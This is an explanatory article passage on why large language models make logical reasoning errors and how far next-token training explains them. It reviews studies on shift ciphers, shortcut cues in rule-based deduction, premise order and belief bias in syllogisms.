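# Logical reasoning failures in large language models: how far next-token training explains them

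## Next-token training, chains of thought and what counts as a reasoning failure

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and writes it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers begin by training them to predict the next piece of text from the text so far, repeating this trillions of times on a huge amount of writing. Models that start out this way can solve equations, write programs and draft legal arguments. They have also made mistakes in logic that few schoolchildren would make, and researchers have argued for years about whether training on prediction causes them. Some hold that a network trained to predict text imitates deduction without performing it. Others reply that predicting a correct argument well enough requires following it.

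### The training objective

The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or parts of words. At every position in a training text the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and an algorithm then adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next would have received more. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, write out the quantity that this process drives down, called the loss:

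−Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, the bar means "given", and the sum runs over every position in every training text. A position adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01.

Deduction has a different standard. Suppose a text states that every vintner in a village belongs to the guild, that every guild member pays a levy, and that Marta is a vintner there. It follows that Marta belongs to the guild, and therefore that she pays the levy. The inference is valid because the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true. It would still be valid if nonsense words replaced "vintner" and "guild".

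The next-token loss doesn't measure whether an inference is valid. When the training text reads "so Marta pays", the loss falls as the model puts more probability on "pays". It falls by the same amount whether the network combined the two rules or relied only on "pays" often appearing near "guild" and "levy". A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data without the inference that makes it right. If the writer had mistakenly written "so Marta is exempt", the loss would have fallen as the model put more probability on "exempt".

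Next-token training does not rule out deduction. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) sets out the usual defence, which rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A good enough next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution of texts, including one made up entirely of flawless proofs.

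Much then depends on what the training texts contain, because lowering the loss brings a model closer to their statistics. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues point out that general text has no explicit link between a line of reasoning and the correct answer, while a collection of correct worked solutions does. They also distinguish certainty from correctness, since a model that moves from an even split between two answers to 90% on the wrong one has become more certain but not more correct. They tested sixteen openly available models and found that in base models, which have had only next-token training, the probability of the right answer did not reliably rise with certainty. The link was generally stronger after further training in instruction-following or reasoning.

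Training also differs from use in that the model always reads the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model is used, it reads its own output instead. For example, the training sentence about Marta's levy follows text that already contains the intermediate conclusion that Marta belongs to the guild. To answer a question, the model has to produce that conclusion itself, and if it writes something false, it must continue from there. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch can make one early mistake lead to a series of further mistakes.

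### Forward passes, written steps and reasoning models

To produce one token, a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) sends the text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, treats this as a fixed computational depth. Each layer does an enormous amount of work in parallel, but the amount of work that can happen in sequence is limited, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains. If a user asks whether Marta pays the levy and allows only a one-word reply, the model must fit both reasoning steps into a single pass. Two steps are few, but a thousand steps will not fit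 if each needs the result of the one before and none can run in parallel.

A model can get around this by writing down its intermediate results, because each new token brings another forward pass that can use everything written so far. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got existing models to produce it, without retraining, by putting a few worked examples, usually eight, before the question. One problem involved a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked for the answer alone, but with worked examples to follow, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical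 chains and did worse than they had without them. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later proved that written steps widen the range of problems a network of fixed depth can solve.

Reasoning models get further training to write long chains of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

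OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, had it write 16 solutions to each question, and scored each solution by whether the final answer was correct, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. Training then made solutions that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although the researchers had not asked for longer ones. This objective does include correctness, but only that of the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number despite an invalid step earns the same reward as a sound one.

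### Brittle answers and the survey of failures

An answer is brittle if the model gets a problem right but gets another version with the same logic wrong. One way to test for this is to change the numbers in the cafeteria problem from 23, 20 and 6 to 41, 35 and 8. The right answer becomes 14, but anyone who could solve the first version can solve the second. Other tests reorder the premises, shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question, swap the characters' names or rename the variables in code.

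A single changed answer proves little, since models choose tokens partly at random and can make a mistake on any question. Researchers therefore generate many variants and compare average accuracy on them with accuracy on the originals. If accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, part of the original score depended on something other than the logic. The model may have relied on a shortcut, or it may have seen the published questions and their answers during training. The comparison is fair only if the variants are no harder than the originals. Replacing two-digit numbers with seven-digit ones, for example, doesn't change the logic of a word problem but makes the arithmetic much harder.

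Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed several hundred studies of this and other kinds. They count a response as a reasoning failure if it departs significantly from the expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. They classify failures by the type of reasoning involved and by the type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (intuitive and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (about the physical world). The failure can be fundamental (rooted in the design or training of the models, and visible across many tasks), application-specific (tied to one domain) or a matter of robustness (performance that looks adequate until someone changes an irrelevant detail).

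| | Fundamental | Application-specific | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Weak working memory; biases such as anchoring on the first figure mentioned | Working out what other people believe | Moral verdicts that shift when the dilemma is reworded |
| Formal | Failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B"; failure to combine two known facts; miscounting | School word problems with an unfamiliar structure | Lower accuracy after options or premises change order |
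| Embodied | Poor grasp of size, weight and force | Misjudging which actions an object allows | Robot plans that depend on how the request is phrased |

The survey's categories overlap. Song and colleagues treat cognitive biases, for example, as fundamental in origin and as robustness problems in their effects. The studies they gather date mostly from 2023 to 2025 and test models such as GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini, several generations behind those of late 2026. The "fundamental" category is the most important for judging what next-token training explains, but it is also the least convenient, because it combines the design of the network with the way it was trained. Problems in design and training call for different remedies, and only the training concerns prediction.

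### Four possible sources of a failure

A finer division asks what would have had to be different for the model to get the answer right.

A model may fail a reasoning task because no single forward pass could compute the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) models a pass as a shallow circuit, a network of simple operations with a fixed number of layers, and defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any such circuit can reach. A model that answers without a chain of thought cannot exceed this ceiling, whatever its training data or objective. A deeper network or written reasoning steps can overcome this limit.

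A network may also fail because training did not find the method, even though the network was deep enough to carry it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can cause this. During training, the model sees the correct beginning of each answer, so it can learn to infer later tokens directly from earlier ones, and the part of the problem that requires planning then receives too little training signal. Such a model fails even on new problems of the kind it was trained on. Checking and retrying will not help, because the model has no good plan for a retry to produce. If the same network succeeds after a change in the training objective or data, that is strong evidence that the failure came from training rather than insufficient depth.

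In other cases the model has learned the method but applies it unreliably. If each token has a chance ε of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 13% when ε is 0.01 and n is 200. This formula assumes that errors are never corrected, so a model that corrects its own errors can do much better. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example from tasks in which a model must follow the rules of a simple abstract machine. A second language model, used as a judge, attributed the stronger models' failures to losing track of the machine's current state during long runs rather than to misunderstanding the rules. The boundary between lacking a method and applying it unreliably is not always so clear. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that led to wrong answers,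 46% were nearly right apart from a small error, such as a miscalculation or one missing step, while 54% had serious faults of understanding or coherence.

Finally, an apparent reasoning failure can come from an error in the test. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, ran twelve models on school-level word problems in eleven languages and found that the Bengali and Chinese translations of some problems had lost a clause needed for the solution. The models solved the problems as translated, but their answers were marked as reasoning failures because the answer key was for the original versions.

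Next-token training is much more relevant to some of these sources of failure than to others. We can suspect it most directly when a network was deep enough to carry out a method but never learned it. It may also contribute to unreliable execution, since teacher forcing gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A limit of depth would apply to any network of the same size, however it was trained, and a missing clause in Bengali is not evidence about training.

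Identifying the cause of a particular failure is harder than listing possible causes. Beesetty had a language model sort wrong solutions into categories, including "collapse" (the solution mentions a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it) and "drift" (the solution starts correctly, then a later error spreads). Half of the failures, 775 of 1,546, showed signs of more than one category. The most common failure therefore depended on the order of checking: it was collapse in all twelve models when the procedure checked for collapse first, and drift in eleven of them when it checked for drift first. Native speakers agreed almost perfectly with the judging model on which answers were wrong, but hardly better than chance on which wrong answers were cases of collapse. Giving the judging model the same instructions as the speakers closed much of this gap. Still, transcripts are weak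 evidence of what causes failures. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one thing, such as the training data, the number of layers or whether the model may write out steps.

The technology behind the documented failures has also produced results that few people expected from it. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which quantities are hard to compute (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). That same month, Beesetty reported that 64 of Claude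 Sonnet 5's 195 answers to school-level word problems were marked wrong, though the faulty translations make it hard to say how many of those errors were the model's own. All of these models began with next-token training, so any explanation that attributes the wrong answers to that training must also be consistent with the proofs.

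## Shift ciphers: accuracy that depends on how common the answer is

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what should be hard for a system trained to predict internet text. They expected accuracy to depend on how often a task appears in such text and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of writing. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should make no difference. They then tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on eleven simple tasks, including decoding shift ciphers.

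A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode it, a reader counts back 13 places from each letter: f gives s, g gives t, n gives a, and l gives y. With a shift of 12, "stay" becomes "efmk", and the reader decodes it the same way but counts back one fewer place for each letter.

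A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, because members of online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, 1 because it is the simplest example and 3 because Julius Caesar used it. Shift ciphers separate difficulty from rarity, which makes it easier to tell which one causes the errors. In most subjects this is difficult because hard problems are also rare.

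Each prompt named the shift, showed one English sentence with its encoded form, and asked the model to decode another sentence. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary news sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and at least half at a shift of 13. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain why the model did so much worse at 2 than at 1 and 3. Network depth is not a good explanation either, because a table of 26 letter pairs is the same size for every shift, so a network that can store one for 13 could have stored one for 12. The obvious remaining difference is how often the training text included examples of each shift.

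*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, added three models. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on shift ciphers of every kind. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

### Bayes' rule and the pull of familiar sentences

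The prediction about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule. Let the input be the encoded text and the output a candidate decoding:

p(output | input) = p(input | output) × p(output) / p(input)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the likelihood and the prior. The likelihood, p(input | output), measures how well a candidate fits the encoded text. The prior, p(output), is how probable the candidate is as a piece of writing, regardless of the encoded text. For someone who has mastered the cipher, the likelihood is 1 for the right decoding and 0 for all others, so the prior has no influence. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some likelihood to wrong candidates, so the prior can change which candidate ranks highest.

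One test sentence said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". A shift of 13 turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq", a difference of one letter. GPT-4 answered "changed". To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model assigns the encoded word a likelihood of 0.9 under "chanted" and only 0.02 under "changed", but "changed" is 100 times more probable in that sentence. Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model would give the wrong word a probability of about 69%. McCoy and colleagues made a set of such sentences by altering one word in ordinary ones, and both models returned the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

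A broader test used 100 news sentences in three versions. One original was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some of its words gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the result gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the originals and 13% of the shuffled sentences. The encoded versions were about equally improbable, so the gap comes from how probable the decoded sentences are.

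If a model has barely learned a cipher, every candidate decoding fits the encoded text about equally well, so the output depends almost entirely on the prior. One sentence, encoded with a shift of 10, described a doctor of humanities who had been a university professor and founded a newspaper. Its first words, "As a doctor", become "Kc k nymdyb". GPT-4's decoding began "To be or not to be, that is the question" and continued with Hamlet's speech. The word lengths don't match, since the second encoded word has one letter and "be" has two. In at least one case with a shift of 12, the encoded text influenced the output slightly more. The right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the correct lengths, and the fourth is correct.

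McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem a model has to solve and to predict its behaviour, without claiming that the model actually multiplies a likelihood by a prior. In the 2024 version, they concede that next-token prediction may not be the only objective with these effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour high-probability text, and any statistical learner would probably do worse on rare tasks. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the contents of the training text shape the errors, but much weaker evidence that predicting one token at a time causes them. It also included no human participants. People, too, process probable sentences more easily, though the researchers suspect that the effect on accuracy would be smaller.

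### Probability, memorisation and noisy steps

In these tests GPT-4 had to answer without first writing out any steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 an example decoded one letter per line and asked them to decode the same way. GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy with these steps, after scoring zero on most shifts without them.

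The researchers used single seven-letter words, sorted into five groups by how probable an older model, GPT-2, found them. The most probable group included "mariner" and the least probable included strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded the words with all 25 shifts and compared the results with what different ways of solving the task would produce:

- A model that applied the rule flawlessly would score 100% everywhere.
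- Memorisation would produce a peak at 13, the most common shift.
- A step-by-step method with some chance of error at each step would do worse the further it had to count. Going back 25 places is the same as going forward one, so the distance for a shift of n is the smaller of n and 26 − n. That makes 13 the hardest shift.
- Reliance on the prior would raise accuracy on probable words above accuracy on improbable ones.

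GPT-4's results showed all of these patterns except the flawless one. Accuracy declined from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13, where counting alone predicts the lowest score. A regression that included all the factors together found a clear effect of each (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The sizes are easiest to see in the counts for two of the shifts, with 100 words in each group:

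| | Shift 4: all written letters right | Shift 4: final answer right | Shift 13: all written letters right | Shift 13: final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable words | 26 | 53 | 16 | 70 |
| Least probable words | 21 | 8 | 16 | 26 |

The word's probability had little effect on which letters GPT-4 wrote correctly. At a shift of 13, it got all seven letters right equally often for real words and for nonsense. The large gap, 70 versus 26, appeared only when it combined the letters into a final answer.

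The final answer often corrected a mistake in the written letters. For 55 of the 100 probable words at a shift of 13, the written letters contained an error but the final answer was correct. If errors strike each letter independently, a 16% rate of fully correct seven-letter words implies that about 77% of individual letters were right. A typical faulty chain would then have only one or two wrong letters, and an English speaker could easily turn "marinfr" into "mariner". The same tendency caused errors when the correct answer was nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 of the improbable strings, then gave a different final answer for 14 of them.

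The counts also help to separate memorisation from noise. Over both groups of words, the letters GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought were all correct 47 times out of 200 at a shift of 4 and 32 times at a shift of 13, as expected if moving further through the alphabet brings more errors. Yet the final answers were correct 61 times at 4 and 96 times at 13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for the common shift, 13, GPT-4 could also go directly from the encoded word to a memorised answer, which could correct a faulty chain.

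An effect of probability shows that the prior influences the answer, but it doesn't show that the model only imitates deduction by association, because the prior can have this influence even when the model also makes an inference. Several of the findings suggest that GPT-4 did make one. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. The number prompt spelled out the subtraction, but accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13 when a letter prompt did the same. At shifts of 20 to 23, many of the wrong letters were the ones GPT-4 would have reached by counting the right number of places in the wrong direction. This is a mistake in carrying out a procedure, which familiarity with certain words would not produce. The written letters also mattered, since accuracy fell back to roughly its level without a chain of thought when GPT-4 had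 to write an asterisk in place of each one.

Using the prior to some extent also helps a decoder whose letters are unreliable. Most real messages consist of ordinary words, so correcting towards ordinary words raises accuracy on them. GPT-4 gave the prior too much weight, even against letters it had decoded correctly. Its errors when it wrote out the steps look more like an unreliably applied method than a missing one, while the lines from *Hamlet* look like a missing method.

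### Reasoning models and later tests

The effect persists in a model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tasks with o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%. But the gap between the two kinds of sentence was no smaller, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38.

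The model also tended to write more tokens before answering when the correct answer was improbable. On the most probable sentences, o1-preview was about as accurate at a shift of 12 as at 13, and it was less accurate at 12 only when the sentences were less probable. But even on the most probable sentences, it used far more tokens at 12, the rarer shift. McCoy and colleagues propose two causes for the effect of answer probability, and both could operate. Generating text may favour probable words in the chain of thought just as it does in an answer, and a model that compares several lines of reasoning may choose the one with the most plausible result.

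o1's chains of thought were hidden, but those of other reasoning models give some evidence for the second cause. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, to decode random nonsense words. It repeatedly questioned its decoding because the result was not English, and it ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1 solved the one such problem they gave it, after a long chain in which it objected that the text "does not make sense in English". Checking whether a result is plausible helps with most problems, but here it counted against the right answer.

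Musawi and Lu also tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. At a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 English texts but only 7 of 25 nonsense texts. They think it had memorised the encoded forms of some English words, though a strong prior would produce the same gap. When they asked GPT-4o for a decoding program instead, every program it wrote worked for every shift and both kinds of text. They suspect it had memorised the code as well. Even so, a model that can write a general method may fail to carry it out.

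Reasoning models have since come close to a perfect score on probable words. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, took the most probable group of Prabhakar and colleagues' words and tested 25 at each of the 25 shifts, asking for step-by-step reasoning without a worked example. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% of them at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for the largest Llama 3.1. Because o3-mini made only ten mistakes in 625 words, rare shifts could not have been much harder for it, on average, than common ones. The experiment included no improbable words, so it did not test the weakness that remained in o1-preview.

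In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (November 2026), Cheng, Griffiths and Snell measured three small models' priors over shifts by giving them random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced each one. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so an unbiased model would spread its probability evenly. Each model clearly favoured some shifts, and the favourites differed between models. One version of Google's Gemma 3 put most of its probability around a single low shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher. These models have between one and four billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026. The 45-point gap is not much better as a guide, because it comes from a model released in September 2024 and reasoning models have improved a great deal since then.

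## Deduction from stated rules: correct answers from statistical cues

On shift ciphers, GPT-4's accuracy depended on how common the task and the answer were, but the model also seemed to carry out part of the procedure. Some researchers make the stronger claim that language models don't deduce anything, and that even their correct answers come from statistical association. Problems that state all their facts and rules are a good test of this claim, because solving them takes no outside knowledge.

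### The association argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The next-token loss measures how well a model predicts human text, not whether its inferences are valid.
2. Human text is full of shortcuts, which can be cues such as familiar phrases, similar problems and plausible endings.
3. Training picks up whatever lowers the loss, and such cues are easier to learn than a general method of inference.
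4. A trained model therefore answers by association, and it is reliable only where the cues are.

Text almost certainly contains such cues. Training may lead a model to rely on them instead of applying the stated rules, but this has to be tested, and the result could differ between tasks and models.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what the models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds text word by word from probabilities, so its output resembles its training text but may not match any of it. Kambhampati argues that this explains both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements. He sees nothing in their training or use that would carry out the search that hard reasoning problems often require. He accepts that pattern-finding can produce right answers, but he counts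 it as reasoning only if the system can also establish that an answer is correct.

His evidence comes from planning. GPT-4 produced correct plans for 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. When his group renamed the objects and actions, GPT-4's performance collapsed, although ordinary planning programs were unaffected.

If models work by association, their accuracy should fall when the names or the typical problems change but the logic does not, and identifiable cues should predict their mistakes. A model that deduces should do about as well with nonsense words as with familiar ones, and its accuracy should not depend on how the problems were selected. A drop in accuracy after renaming is weak evidence of association by itself, since people also find abstract problems harder than familiar ones. A cleaner test would use a task the network is certainly able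 to solve and training data the researchers control completely.

### If-then rules and the number of rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran such a test with facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice. In a small example, Alice is kind, anyone kind is patient, and anyone kind and patient is calm. A solver can find out whether Alice is calm by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions are already established, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating. This example takes two rounds, so it has a depth of 2. The test problems had 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and a depth of at most 6. The answer was "true" if the queried adjective followed from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise.

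The network was BERT, a small transformer that Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first showed that it was large enough for the task. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This version solved every problem up to a depth of 10, using only a small share of the parameters.

They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on problems generated in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random, then computes which adjectives follow. The answers-first method picks at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem of this kind, but some problems are more common under one than the other. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method and held some back for testing.

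| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A model trained on a mixture of the two had high accuracy on both. But when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first method to allow more alternative proofs, the model scored only 55.2% at depth 6, compared with 50% for guessing.

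The simplest cue that BERT could use was the number of rules. An extra rule can make more conclusions provable but can't make a provable conclusion unprovable. Suppose there are five adjectives, Alice has one of them, and the question is about another. With no rules, the answer is always "false". Only one of the 20 possible rules of the form "if X, then Y" leads directly from the known adjective to the one in question, so with one random rule the answer is "true" 5% of the time. With two different random rules this rises to about 12%, and with all 20 the answer is always "true".

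The same thing happened in the rules-first data. The answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model that counted 80 rules and answered "true" would be right more than nine times out of ten without applying any of them. Combinations of cues could predict the answer even better. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of answers were "true", rising to 97.5% if the rules also had a certain average length and to 99.1% if there were also exactly 58 rules. In the answers-first data, more rules also meant more "true" answers, but the relationship followed a different curve, so a model that had learned the curve from one dataset would make mistakes on the other.

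To check whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which half the answers were "true" for any number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on the original data dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems. A model trained on the balanced data did better on answers-first problems, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%. The number of rules therefore explains part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other cues, which they could not remove because balancing even one combination of three cues would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems.

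This is strong evidence that training can lead a network to rely on statistical cues even when it is able to carry out the correct method. It is weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because BERT was first trained to fill in missing words and then trained only to label each problem "true" or "false". Those labels were always correct, so the shortcuts developed even though the training objective measured right answers. But the objective gave no credit for correct intermediate conclusions, and BERT could not write any down.

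BERT may also have learned something besides cues. The model trained on rules-first problems got 99.3% of answers-first problems right at depth 2. It may have learned a method that worked for short chains and relied on cues for longer ones.

### The order of the premises

Large language models can write out their proofs, which makes their mistakes easier to examine. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested four models on problems adapted from Zhang and colleagues, using invented words, as in "If fum, then wozz". Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. They listed the same rules in the order the proof needs them, in reverse, or shuffled to one of three degrees.

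With 12 rules listed in the order the proof uses them, GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5% of the conclusions. With the rules in other orders, it proved between 76.0% and 84.5%. PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% in proof order to 57.5% in reverse order. GPT-3.5-turbo proved 30.0% in proof order and at most 2.0% in the other orders.

The most common mistake was to invent a fact. The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they sometimes stated that the missing condition was true without deriving it. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 30.0% when the order was reversed.

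Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school word problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and loses 10 of them on the way home. He then spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. The reordered version mentioned the loss last but still said it happened on the way home. All four models got this version wrong, and one subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. The overall drop may exaggerate the usual effect of reordering, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail and could use them in the test.

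The paper concludes that people are much less sensitive to premise order, but the comparison is weak. The paper relies on earlier experiments, including one by Girotto and colleagues (1997) in which order had no significant effect on simple "if P, then Q" inferences. That experiment varied whether the rule or the fact came first, which is very different from shuffling 12 rules. A person given 12 shuffled rules would also have to search back and forth for the next one.

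Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the models' left-to-right design, the training objective or the mix of training data. Song and colleagues cite evidence that the design alone can create a bias towards certain orders, whatever the data, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

The association argument correctly predicts that order should matter, but it does not easily explain the accuracy that remained. Invented words have no associations from training, yet GPT-4-turbo still wrote completely valid proofs for at least 76% of the 12-rule problems in every order. Its errors seem to come more from applying a method unreliably than from lacking one. All four models are older than the first reasoning models.

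### Believable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it can be valid even if the conclusion is false. Psychologists have long known that people confuse validity with truth. For example, people often accept the argument that every student reads and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. This argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not include any students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

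In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new syllogisms to people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), describes the 12 sets of four arguments. The four arguments in each set shared three categories, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion.

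People and models were both more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The main bias was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. In an earlier experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. The individual arguments that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models. On a harder task, choosing the cards that could show an if-then rule to be false, the larger models generally did better than the human participants.

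These results make brittleness weaker evidence that models can't reason at all. Content also affects people's reasoning, so sensitivity to it doesn't prove that a system can't deduce. Models and people may still reason differently, and on the card task their errors followed different patterns. Lampinen and colleagues propose two ways training could create the bias. Models may copy the faulty inferences that people write down, or they may favour believable conclusions because most text is believable and this helps to predict it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training models on altered data, which the researchers did not do.

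In newer models, written reasoning removes most of the effect of belief. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured how much more accurate a model was when belief supported the right answer than when it conflicted with it. On their scale, 0 means belief has no influence and 1 means it decides every answer. Qwen3-14B, an openly available reasoning model, scored 0.213 when it answered directly and 0.014 when it reasoned step by step first. When answering directly, it correctly labelled 97% of valid arguments as valid if their conclusions were true, but only 61% if their conclusions were false.

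The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity just before a model answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They found a direction for "true" and "false" in the same way. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions from control tasks were much less similar. Pushing a model's activity along the truth direction could change whether it answered "valid" or "invalid", so the overlap affects the answers.

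Other work on internal mechanisms points to a similar mixture. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises results from Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), who found a three-stage circuit for syllogisms. The circuit suppresses the term the two premises share and passes on the remaining information, while other parts of the network add interference from beliefs. A model that worked only by association would not need such a circuit.

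The bias now varies widely between models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models and found an average accuracy gap of 10.8 percentage points between arguments where logic and belief agreed and those where they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 among the weaker ones. These figures don't measure the effect of belief alone, because the researchers classed arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable. On Japanese syllogisms that set logic against belief, *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) reports accuracy of 99.7% for GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, and 7.2% for Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Qwen3-32B scored above 99% with or without written reasoning, so writing out the steps is not always necessary.

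### Changing one connective

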